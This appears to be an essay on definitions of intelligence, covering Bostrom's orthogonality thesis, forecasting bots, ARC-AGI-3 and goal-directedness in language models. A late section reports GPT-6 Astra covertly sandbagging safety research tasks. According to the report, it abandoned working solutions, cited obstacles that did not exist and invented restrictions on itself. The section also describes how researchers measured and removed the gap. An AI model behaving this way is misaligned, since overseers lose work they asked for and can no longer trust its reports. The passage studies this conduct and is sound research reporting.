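The definitions so far measure intelligence by what an agent achieves. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) instead used "intelligence" for the skill behind the achievement, something like instrumental rationality, which he described as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

The dinner-party host uses all of this when his oven breaks. He predicts that nobody will repair it before eight, realises that he could use the neighbour's oven, and works backwards from eight to decide when to carry the roast next door. If a power cut then hits the whole street and ruins dinner, he has still reasoned well.

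Defining intelligence as skill in choosing means to ends makes some cases easier to handle than they are under optimization power. An AI that can't affect anything outside its computer achieves nothing, but it may plan superbly. A foolish person who gets a bank password gains a lot of power but no skill. However, Bostrom gave no formula or unit for measuring this skill. Psychologists have written tests of rational thinking for people, but his paper was about machines that nobody had built.

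Bostrom chose this meaning because he wanted to work out what different kinds of systems would do, not whether their behaviour would be prudent or morally justified. He warned that a system could fail those standards and still be very powerful. Similarly, someone deciding whether to buy a better lock wants to know how good the local burglars are at picking locks, whether or not it is sensible for them to steal.

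### Parfit's man and his Tuesdays

Many philosophers think rationality requires more than skill in choosing means, because some aims are irrational in themselves. Bostrom took his example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone.

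Parfit imagined a man who does not care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. On Monday, the man can choose an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday, or one with anaesthetic on Wednesday that will leave him slightly sore. He prefers Tuesday, even though he has the facts right and knows exactly how much it will hurt. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that and asked readers to grant only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he could be excellent at prediction and planning and still lack whatever else full rationality requires.

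*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, calls this reply "a dubious definitional game". The blogger suspects that if Parfit's example works at all, it works because people who are very good at prediction and planning couldn't maintain such an attitude. The irrationality would then be a failure of the skill Bostrom meant.

This is partly right. Suppose the man has booked the operation for Wednesday. On Monday he pays $10 to move it to Tuesday, to avoid the soreness. On Tuesday morning he is desperate to avoid the agony and pays $1,000 to move it back. He ends up with his original appointment and $1,010 less. If he cares about money and predicts well, he will foresee this. But he can avoid the loss without giving up his indifference. He could leave the Wednesday appointment alone, or he could make the Tuesday one impossible to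 cancel, which would be excellent planning even though it leads to agony.

Bostrom made a related point about incoherent beliefs. If a person's probabilities don't add up, a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. Someone who never meets such a bookmaker, or who refuses to bet, loses little by her incoherence and saves the effort of removing it. Instrumental rationality therefore gives an agent no general reason to fix inconsistencies beyond those that hinder its goals.

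### The orthogonality thesis

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. The host's final goal might be a pleasant evening with his friends, and getting an oven is instrumental. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. An extremely intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

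His definition makes this easy to believe, because prediction, planning and the choice of means don't specify an end. A host who wants to serve a roast at eight and a host who wants everybody gone by half past eight can use the same knowledge of ovens, traffic and friends. Becoming a better planner wouldn't by itself give either host a reason to want what the other wants.

The thesis has several qualifications:

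- A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals.
- An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.
- The thesis is about what is possible, not what is easy to build. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a machine that values only digits of pi than one that values human welfare.
- An agent could be extremely intelligent, even superintelligent, without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

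The last of these matters most for the definition. Bostrom replied that even if moral facts exist, and anybody who fully understood them would want to act on them, an agent might be a superb planner and lack the faculty needed to understand them. But he didn't say how many blind spots an agent can have and still be extremely intelligent. A commenter on the Philosophical Disquisitions post thought that any finite reasoner would be better at some means-ends problems than others, and gave the example of a successful seducer who fails at the simpler problem of getting good marks in maths. So Bostrom's definition has the same problem with domains as Yudkowsky's.

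Bostrom also denied that more intelligence is always useful. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little intelligence of its own, and thinking takes time and energy. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Whether extra skill helps an agent is a question of fact for Bostrom, whereas Legg and Hutter define intelligence by average performance, so a more intelligent agent does better on average by definition.

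### Whether the thesis is true by definition

If intelligence is only skill in choosing means to ends, a silly goal does not make an agent unintelligent. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis can then seem to follow merely from how he defines intelligence.

In the best version of this complaint, an agent needs accurate beliefs to predict which means will work, so more intelligence should bring more accurate beliefs. If some of those are moral beliefs, and moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, then a sufficiently intelligent agent couldn't have certain goals. Bostrom could answer with David Hume's theory that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, but he didn't want to depend on it. He suggested that some overriding desire might outweigh the moral beliefs, or that an agent might never acquire them. He also suggested that somebody might build a mind too alien to have beliefs or desires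 but still able to pursue any goal. The blogger at Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this last suggestion merely restates the thesis. He also asks why, if very low intelligence rules out some goals, very high intelligence couldn't rule out others.

Leaving goals out of a definition of intelligence doesn't show that they can vary freely. We could define a good runner as someone who runs fast, without mentioning weight, and it would still be true that no very heavy person is a good runner. Similarly, skill at planning might turn out to bring certain goals with it, and then Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would be false under his own definition.

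The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives three conditions under which intelligence would change an agent's goals. Objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and knowing them would have to compel it to act on them. Häggström is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but philosophers dispute all three parts, and he thinks it deserves a probability above zero. If it were true, a sufficiently intelligent machine that wanted only to make paperclips would give up that goal unless making paperclips was morally right.

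Häggström also gives an example of an intelligent agent that can't keep its goal. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and gives it a choice. If it changes its goal to preserving ecosystems, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the machine changes its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, treats such cases as counterexamples to a strong form of the thesis, which says that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They don't affect the weak form, which requires only that each combination be possible in some environment.

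The strong form can have counterexamples, so it isn't true by definition. The weak form is harder to test, and its defenders can make it harder still. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more and switch goals. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips. It must have been something like "make paperclips until something worthier turns up". If defenders always answer this way, no example can refute the weak form, and Häggström admits that his reply is slightly circular.

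By this definition, a bad goal isn't in itself a lack of intelligence. But the definition doesn't establish whether a very capable planner could have such a goal, which is what people worry about.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the thesis on biological grounds. It claims that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and that a superintelligence that sacrifices everything to paperclips is highly unrealistic. Bostrom also expected even an intelligent alien to care about things like food, injury and offspring, because it would have evolved too, but he thought an artificial mind need not care about any of them. The evolution of animal intelligence is good evidence about which goals usually accompany intelligence in animals, but much weaker evidence about what engineers could build.

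### Russell, Ngo and Carlsmith

In *Human Compatible* (2019), as Häggström quotes it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a similar definition, roughly measuring an entity's intelligence by whether its actions are "likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived". An entity can therefore fail through bad luck or missing information and still count as intelligent, as the sensible player in Legg and Hutter's game with the gun does. Unlike Bostrom's definition, which describes a skill an entity might not be using, Russell's describes what the entity does. It also doesn't mention breadth, so if a thermostat can want anything, it would count as fully intelligent on a literal reading.

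Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) starts from Legg's work and treats intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. The definition is limited to cognitive tasks so that stronger arms don't make a robot more intelligent. An early version also separated understanding how to do a task from being motivated to do it well.

Suppose a child ticks boxes at random on Raven's matrices because she wants to go outside, and she gets a low score. By Russell's definition, she may be acting quite intelligently, since this is the quickest way out of the room. By Ngo's definition, her intelligence depends on whether she could have solved the puzzles if she had tried, which we can't tell from her score.

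Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is further from the goal-achievement tradition. By "more intelligent than humans" he means better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and he says he doesn't mean "optimization power" or "achieving objectives". These mental abilities look more like what an IQ battery is meant to sample than like anything in Legg and Hutter.

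He then adds the goals separately. A system does *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if the model is good enough to predict what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people and its surroundings. For example, such a system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

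AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, does agentic planning but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. A thermostat doesn't plan and has no strategic awareness. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself show that a language model is an agentic planner, because the model may not be choosing its words to promote any objective of its own.

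Carlsmith's wording leaves more to prove. If intelligence means achieving goals, it's almost trivial that a very intelligent agent will achieve its goals. If it means being good at planning, learning and remembering, one must also show that these abilities give an agent power in the world, and that the system is an agent at all. Carlsmith argues for both. He finds the usual comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on cleverer humans, suggestive but "far from airtight", since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and never controlled the fate of mice. Writers who switch between the two meanings without noticing can leave out these arguments, and Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued that the standard case for AI risk involves a similar shift in meaning.

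### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides the work of intelligence into *prediction*, which is working out what will happen, and *steering*, which is acting to bring about a chosen outcome. Their online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains why they treat the two separately.

Predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the sky is blue. If its trainers reward it with the probability it gave to the truth, it should exaggerate, because reporting 100 per cent earns 0.8 on average and honestly reporting 80 per cent earns only 0.68. If they reward it with the logarithm of that probability instead, the honest report scores best on average. With base-2 logarithms, it averages about −0.72, while a report of 90 per cent averages −0.79 and a report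 of 100 per cent risks an infinite penalty. Logarithmic scores also add up to the same total whether the trainers ask about the sky and the pavement together or separately.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good predictors with the same information tend to agree, because there is only one reality to predict, but that good steerers can pursue different outcomes, as when two equally skilled generals fight on opposite sides. They support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that doesn't waste opportunities must act as if it had probabilities for what might happen and a utility function over outcomes. Evidence can correct the probabilities, but the theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes have high utility.

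This view is close to the orthogonality thesis but stricter about consistency than Bostrom was. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, fails, and decides they were sour. If he later refuses to pay a rabbit a small sum to fetch them, then either he wasted energy jumping or he is now missing a bargain. By that standard, Parfit's man steers badly if he pays to move his operation and then pays to move it back. Bostrom allowed for lapses in some domains, so he could still call the man highly intelligent.

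### Forecasting without planning

Forecasting tournaments come close to measuring prediction alone, and AI systems have improved at them quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, which is statistically a tie. They had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025.

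The points are logarithmic, like the scores Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. The professionals would lead by about 20 points if they gave a 61 per cent chance to something that then happened and the bots gave it 50 per cent. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to forecasts of 50.13 per cent and 50 per cent. Individual people did somewhat better than the team result suggests, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

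In September 2026 AI systems also came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. As Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out, the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the contest covered only four months. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion using different questions and an elite group of human forecasters.

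None of this shows that the bots can plan. A typical question is how much a barrel of oil will cost, and the forecaster can't affect the price. A planner has to know what would happen if she did one thing or another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind than on ordinary ones. Experts expect gradual improvement, but still think the systems are behind the best people.

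Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose a host calls the pizza shop only when something has gone wrong with dinner. A forecaster who hears about the call is right to expect a bad dinner, but if the host concluded that he should never call, his friends would go hungry. He needs to know what the call causes, and he often can't learn that from historical records. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

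A forecasting tournament also supplies the questions, which people pursuing a goal usually have to think of themselves. The host has to think of asking whether the neighbour's oven would do, and thinking of it is most of the solution. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests that producing accurate forecasts may now be easier than working out how to use them.

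Betting is an exception, because a market offers only a few possible actions and accurate forecasts are worth money. Even there, rankings by forecast accuracy and by profit can differ. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, although his company missed the top five in the Metaculus Cup. One trader's winnings are weak evidence, since luck could explain some of them, but besides forecasting, a bettor has to choose which bets to make and how much to stake on each.

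Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very good prediction requires steering, because a scientist has to design experiments and change course when she finds she needs stronger magnets. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* replies that running experiments may make a weather model more accurate, but doesn't mean it can control the weather. Both points seem right. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. It had to plan what to look for and where, but only to improve its forecasts.

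## The difference between answering questions and acting

A forecaster can answer a question perfectly without acting on the answer. Most of an IQ battery also requires only answers. Legg and Hutter call such tests *static* because they consist of one-off problems that sample what a person knows and can solve at the time. In a *dynamic* test, the person works through a series of problems, gets feedback from the tester after each one, and has to adapt before the next.

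Legg and Hutter object that static tests don't separate the capacity to learn from the opportunity to learn. Suppose two children each solve 20 of Raven's sixty matrices. One goes to a good school and the other has hardly ever seen a printed puzzle. After a tester spends an hour showing both how the patterns work, the first child scores 24 and the second scores 40. Their equal scores at the start hid a large difference in how fast they learn. Good learners usually end up knowing more, so a static test partly measures learning ability, but it fails for people who have had little to learn from.

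Psychologists seldom give dynamic tests. These tests take much more of the tester's time, and a tester who also teaches may unintentionally help one child more than another. A computer could give the tests to machines, which would remove both problems.

### What acting adds

Even in a dynamic test, the tester usually picks the problems. In a Raven's problem, everything relevant is already on the page, but someone who acts also has to decide what to find out. When the dinner-party host's oven goes cold, he could look at the fuse box, try the hob or ring an electrician. Each takes a few of the minutes he has left, and he has to judge for himself which is worth doing.

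Exploring takes time that an agent could spend earning points. In an example of Legg and Hutter's, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a round and sticks to it. A second agent spends 80 rounds trying things out, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1 point every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 points and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and pulls ahead after that. So whether the exploring was clever depends on how long the game lasts, which isn't a factor when each problem stands alone.

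Mistakes also have different effects when each step depends on the one before. Someone who is right 95 per cent of the time scores about 19 on a test of twenty separate items, but has only about a 36 per cent chance of getting through a twenty-step recipe without a mistake. If she notices and repairs nine out of ten of her mistakes before they do any harm, her chance of success rises to about 90 per cent. An IQ battery gives her little opportunity to show this skill at correcting mistakes, beyond rearranging a few blocks before time runs out.

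Finally, she may have to work out what the task is. An examiner explains each subtest to a person beforehand. Legg and Hutter warn that a dog that fails a test may be unable to do the trick, or may not have understood which trick earns the treat.

### A sealed machine, an adviser and an uninterested child

Three imaginary cases show how much the definitions differ when ability is separated from action. The first is a brilliant machine sealed in a box and unable to affect anything outside it. The second is an adviser, a system that finds excellent plans for other people's goals but has no goals of its own. The third is the child who could solve Raven's matrices but ticks boxes at random so that she can go outside.

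| | Sealed machine | Adviser | Uninterested child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | High or very low, depending on whether the box is part of the machine | Low alone, high if something acts on its advice | Low wherever correct answers earn the reward |
| Optimization power | No more than luck | None by its own ranking | Good, by her own ranking |
| Efficient cross-domain optimization | Close to nothing | None by its own ranking | Good in one domain, unknown in others |
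| Instrumental rationality | High | High | Adequate for getting outside, otherwise unknown |
| IQ battery | No score | High | Low |

The sealed machine's universal intelligence depends on whether the box counts as part of its environment or part of the machine. If the box is an environment, it is only one of the many in the sum. No action changes the reward inside it, so the machine does exactly as well there as any other agent, and it would still excel elsewhere. If the box is part of the machine, the two together never do anything and score about as well as a stone. Legg and Hutter don't seem troubled by this kind of case. They say that if an agent has no wish to affect its environment, its intelligence is unobservable and "of no practical consequence". That seems too hasty when somebody might let the machine out, because anyone deciding whether to open the box has good reason to care how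 intelligent the machine is.

The adviser has no ranking of outcomes, so an observer who wants to measure its optimization power has to use someone else's. Suppose the host would get his favourite evening one time in four without the adviser, and always gets it with the adviser's help. By his ranking, that help is worth 2 bits. The next client may want the opposite kind of evening, and the adviser would then get credit for making the guests leave. Muehlhauser and Salamon's version of efficient cross-domain optimization refers to the agent's own preferences, so the adviser scores zero under it. The adviser does best under Bostrom's definition, which counts skill at prediction and planning regardless of who supplies the goal.

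An adviser that only answers questions would do badly on the universal intelligence measure if it ignored its rewards. But someone could write a short program that asks the adviser at every turn which action would bring the most reward, and then takes that action. The program is simple and the adviser still has no goals, but together they could score extremely well. Turning a very good adviser into a very good agent may therefore take only a few lines of code. Researchers do something similar when they connect a language model to a game.

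The child would get about eight or nine of Raven's sixty problems right by ticking answers at random. She may still be doing well by her own ranking of outcomes. If sessions normally end that early only one time in sixteen, she scores 4 bits of optimization power. Universal intelligence doesn't distinguish inability from unwillingness, since an agent that collects no reward gets a low score whatever the reason. Legg and Hutter's remedy would be to find a treat she cares about. An experienced examiner might notice that she wasn't trying and discard the result, but still wouldn't know what she could have scored.

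### Paying people to try harder

Psychologists distinguish *maximal performance*, the best a person can do, from *typical performance*, what they do on an ordinary day. A catering student shows something close to her maximal performance when she cooks for an examiner, and her typical performance when she cooks at home. To measure maximal performance, a tester has to tell people they are being tested, ask them to do their best, and keep the test short enough that they can sustain the effort. IQ tests are meant to measure maximal performance, while optimization power measures what an agent brought about on a particular occasion, whether or not it was trying.

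An IQ score is a good estimate of someone's maximum ability only if they try. In *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*, Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011) pooled experiments that offered rewards for good performance, and estimated that the rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. If that were right, many low scores would partly reflect boredom.

They have since retracted the paper. Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) explains that their data included a 1978 study by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist whom the US National Institute of Mental Health had found to have fabricated results in other work. Breuning had reported that record albums, portable radios and tickets to sporting events boosted children's IQ scores. Without his study, the effect shrank, and all four of the authors' checks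 showed strong signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print experiments that find an effect. After they corrected for this bias, the estimate was 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, and they could no longer rule out that there was no effect. The second half of the paper, which followed a group of people over time, didn't use Breuning's data. They found no errors in it but retracted the whole paper.

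Bates (2025) argues in *Is Trying Harder Enough?* that effort makes no difference to test scores. Part of his case is that people judge how hard they tried by how well they think they did. Among 393 adults, effort reported after a test correlated with scores at 0.24, but effort promised beforehand correlated at only 0.03. He then gave 500 adults a paper-folding test, offered a randomly chosen half £2 if they improved by at least one item, and tested everyone again. The offer raised the effort they intended to make, but the estimated effect of that extra effort on their scores was almost zero (0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of effort).

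When Bates repeated the experiment with 1,237 adults, the estimate was 0.27, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.62. That is a gain of about 4 IQ points, with an interval from a loss of 1 to a gain of 9. Bates correctly counts this as a second failure to find an effect, but an interval this wide is weak evidence that there's no effect. His volunteers had also signed up to take tests for money, so most of them were presumably trying already. The experiments are fairly good evidence that a small bonus doesn't make willing adults much better at IQ tests, but they provide very little evidence about its effect on a child who isn't trying.

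### Controlling a simulated system

For more than forty years, psychologists have also studied *complex problem solving* by asking people to run a simulated system, such as a factory or a small town. Newer tasks are smaller. For example, a person might see three sliders, for water, light and fertiliser, and three gauges, for the height, colour and health of some plants. Nobody tells her which slider affects which gauge. She first experiments freely, then has to bring all three gauges to target values in a few moves.

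Unlike in Matrix Reasoning, she has to choose which experiments to run, and her choices affect what she learns. Moving one slider shows her what it does, but if she moves all three at once and the plants grow, she won't know why. A gauge may also drift by itself, which she can discover by spending a move changing nothing.

*Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with a total of 13,740 participants. Researchers had suggested at different times that the two abilities were identical or completely separate. The average correlation between them was 0.43, which supports neither view. Intelligence scores therefore account for about 19 per cent (0.43 squared) of the differences in problem solving.

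If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.43 means that people with an IQ of 130 will on average be about 0.87 standard deviations above the mean at controlling such systems, though about one in six of them will be below average. By comparison, the seven main subtests of the WAIS-5 correlate with one another at about 0.5, and a new subtest that fitted in equally well would correlate at about 0.66 with the sum of the seven. Controlling a simulated system therefore seems to have noticeably less in common with an IQ test than the test's own subtests do, though the comparison is rough because many studies used shorter intelligence tests than the WAIS.

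At most part of the other 81 per cent reflects a separate talent for acting. Some of it must be measurement error, especially in the older simulations, where a person often ran one large system once and an early mistake could spoil everything that followed. Knowledge matters too, since somebody who has worked in a factory has a head start in running a simulated one. Some of the rest may be skill at exploring, or patience. A single correlation can't separate these factors.

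Stadler and colleagues also found that the most recent approach to measuring problem solving gave the strongest correlations with intelligence. The newer tests may be more accurate and show how close the two abilities always were. Or psychologists may have turned the systems into reasoning puzzles by making them small enough to score reliably. Both could be true, and someone who cares about running real factories would want to know how much each explanation contributes to the result.

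### ARC-AGI-3 and the counting of actions

ARC-AGI-3 is a dynamic test with an automated tester, rather like the one Legg and Hutter wanted. Chollet's first two ARC-AGI tests were static. A system saw a few examples of a pattern on a coloured grid and had to apply it to a new grid, much as in Raven's matrices. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, describes the first two in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* as measuring "passive fluid intelligence". The third version consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win.

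When the test came out in March 2026, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game and that the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the tester divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed and squares the result, with a maximum of 1. Only moves that change the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. If a person finishes a level in 20 actions, an AI that takes 40 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 200 gets 1 per cent.

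A system could therefore solve every level and still score below 1 per cent if it took more than ten times as many actions as the human baseline. That baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. A person who needed 1.4 times as many actions as that player would have scored about 51 per cent.

Still, scores were much lower on games than on puzzles. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first ARC-AGI test and 90.4 per cent on the second, which both use puzzles, but 30.2 per cent on the third, which uses games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Slow play doesn't explain the drop, because only six of the 25 public games had been solved by then.

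The gap closed within weeks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with one set-up and 62.7 per cent with another. On 96 per cent of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and on average it used about half as many. This comparison favours people, because it leaves out everyone who gave up. Once a model worked out a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to win. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

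The two scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, the model has to rely on the notes it chose to write down. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent with that harness, even with its extra reasoning turned off, but between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the standard one, depending on the setting. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent when the harness discarded its reasoning after each action and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept it. A person who forgot all her reasoning after every move would also do badly at these games, however bright she was. As with the sealed machine, the score depends on what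 one counts as part of the agent.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent in December with the more helpful harness. The best entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose winning programs are open source and can run offline, scored 72.56 per cent.

It is less clear how far this skill carries over to other games. The format has been public since March, so developers could have trained models on similar games. When the researcher Guanghan Ning tried Opus 5 on his private set of interactive puzzles, it improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, it output the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning did not test Astra, which may well generalise better. ARC Prize says that Astra's score is not proof of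 general intelligence, because in these games the same move always has the same effect and there is a fixed goal to find. The same plan may not work twice for the dinner-party host, since his friends may be late, and he can change his goal by deciding to order pizza.

### Abilities that language models don't use

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can act well and did so on that occasion. A low score, like the child's, could mean either that the ability was missing or that it wasn't used. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by defining *goal-directedness* as a model's willingness to use its abilities towards a given goal. They used tasks that require several abilities at once and took account of the model's abilities.

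Goal-directedness differs from an ordinary score because it measures how fully a model uses its abilities. Suppose one model could earn 90 points on a task by using its abilities fully, but earns 60. A weaker model could earn at most 50, and earns 49. The first performs better, but the second is more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed. Those models were from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for current ones, but it shows that a language model can fall short of its own abilities even when nobody has given it a reason to.

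The method also takes the goal as given, but a capable model might have other goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with harmful aims may still be helpful because being helpful serves those aims. As a system becomes more capable, its success on a task therefore becomes weaker evidence of its aims, which is a reason to study its internal representations as well as its behaviour.

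OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, the model that had done so well at the games, sometimes didn't use its abilities. In August 2026, its researchers noticed that when they gave Astra safety research to do, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project was stuck for days until they switched to another model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes the experiment that followed. The researchers made two versions of each coding task, one that looked like safety research and one that looked like research on improving AI's capabilities. The versions differed only in their names, comments and documentation. The researchers graded the work against a checklist that the model couldn't see. Astra completed about 16 per cent of the items in the capabilities version and 10 per cent in the safety version. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well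 on both.

Open refusals explain little of the 6-point gap. The gap was still 5 points when the researchers excluded them, and 4.7 when they also excluded cases where Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to hold back. It fell to 0.75 only when they excluded every case in which the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. This links doubt to poor work but doesn't prove that the doubt caused it.

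In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes Marcus Williams's simple explanation that Astra finds these tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. Much safety research does look dubious out of context, since it involves work such as training models to evade monitors. Telling Astra to be careful widened the performance gap by 50 per cent, which fits this explanation. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically hiding its abilities or trying to obstruct safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in Astra's written reasoning.

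The best evidence that Astra could have done better comes from a change to the model itself. The researchers suspected one set of training examples, because training on it made models more likely to invent restrictions on what they were allowed to do. They estimated how those examples had changed Astra's internal settings and subtracted that change. Astra then did better on the safety tasks, and the gap disappeared. Further experiments didn't show that the examples alone had caused the problem, but the improvement suggests that Astra had been able to do the missing work. An examiner can't make this kind of change to the child, and can only offer her a better treat and test her again.

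## How far ahead an agent plans

Anyone who measures success has to decide when to measure it. In Legg and Hutter's example, one agent earns 0.9 points in every round, and the other explores for its first 80 rounds. The first agent leads until round 640, and the second leads after that.

Legg and Hutter think some disagreements about human intelligence also come from this question of timescale. A young child learns quickly but can't do many things that adults find easy. If an agent has to solve a problem at once, success depends largely on experience. If it has unlimited time, it can try one solution after another until something works, which takes very little intelligence. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. This is sensible, but a formula also needs to specify how much an early point is worth compared with a late one.

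### Discounting and the effective horizon

The usual method is *geometric discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a fixed number, γ (gamma), for every round of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten rounds away is worth about 0.42 now, and the same reward a hundred rounds away is worth about 0.004.

The discounted weights of all future rounds, 1 + γ + γ² and so on, add up to 1/(1 − γ), which Legg and Hutter call the *effective horizon*. For γ = 0.95 it is 20, so the whole future counts as much as 20 undiscounted rounds. An agent with this discount won't plan much further than 20 rounds ahead, but there is no sharp cut-off, because the rounds after the twentieth still have about 36 per cent of the total weight.

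The table shows how the two agents compare at different discount rates. Each score is an average per round, weighted by the discounting.

| γ | Effective horizon | Steady agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 rounds | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 rounds | 0.90 | 0.94 |

They tie when γ is about 0.9983, which gives a horizon of about 600 rounds.

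Legg and Hutter reject every fixed horizon, because there is always some task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They also wanted a single definition of intelligence, and each value of γ gives a different one.

Legg and Hutter considered a discount that doesn't require choosing a horizon. It gives round 1 a weight of 1, round 2 a weight of 1/4, round 3 a weight of 1/9, and so on. At round k, about half of the remaining weight falls within the next k rounds, so an agent looks further ahead as it gets older. They found this appealing because people who are k years old don't usually plan more than about k years ahead.

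### The playground slide

In the end they chose a simpler approach, limiting the total reward in any environment to 1. The designer of each environment then decides how much of the reward comes early and how much comes late.

One of their environments is a playground slide. In each round, an agent at the bottom can rest or climb. Resting in round k earns 2^−(k+4), and climbing earns nothing. An agent at the top always slides down in the next round, which earns 2^−k. Over the first two rounds, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.047, while climbing and then sliding earns 1/4, or 0.25.

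An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, because resting earns 1/32 and climbing earns nothing. Legg and Hutter's two simplest learners do this, except when one of their occasional random moves takes them up the ladder. The learner that looks two rewards ahead climbs the ladder. If the ladder took two rounds to climb, that learner would also stay at the bottom, even though climbing twice and then sliding would earn 0.125 and resting for three rounds only about 0.055.

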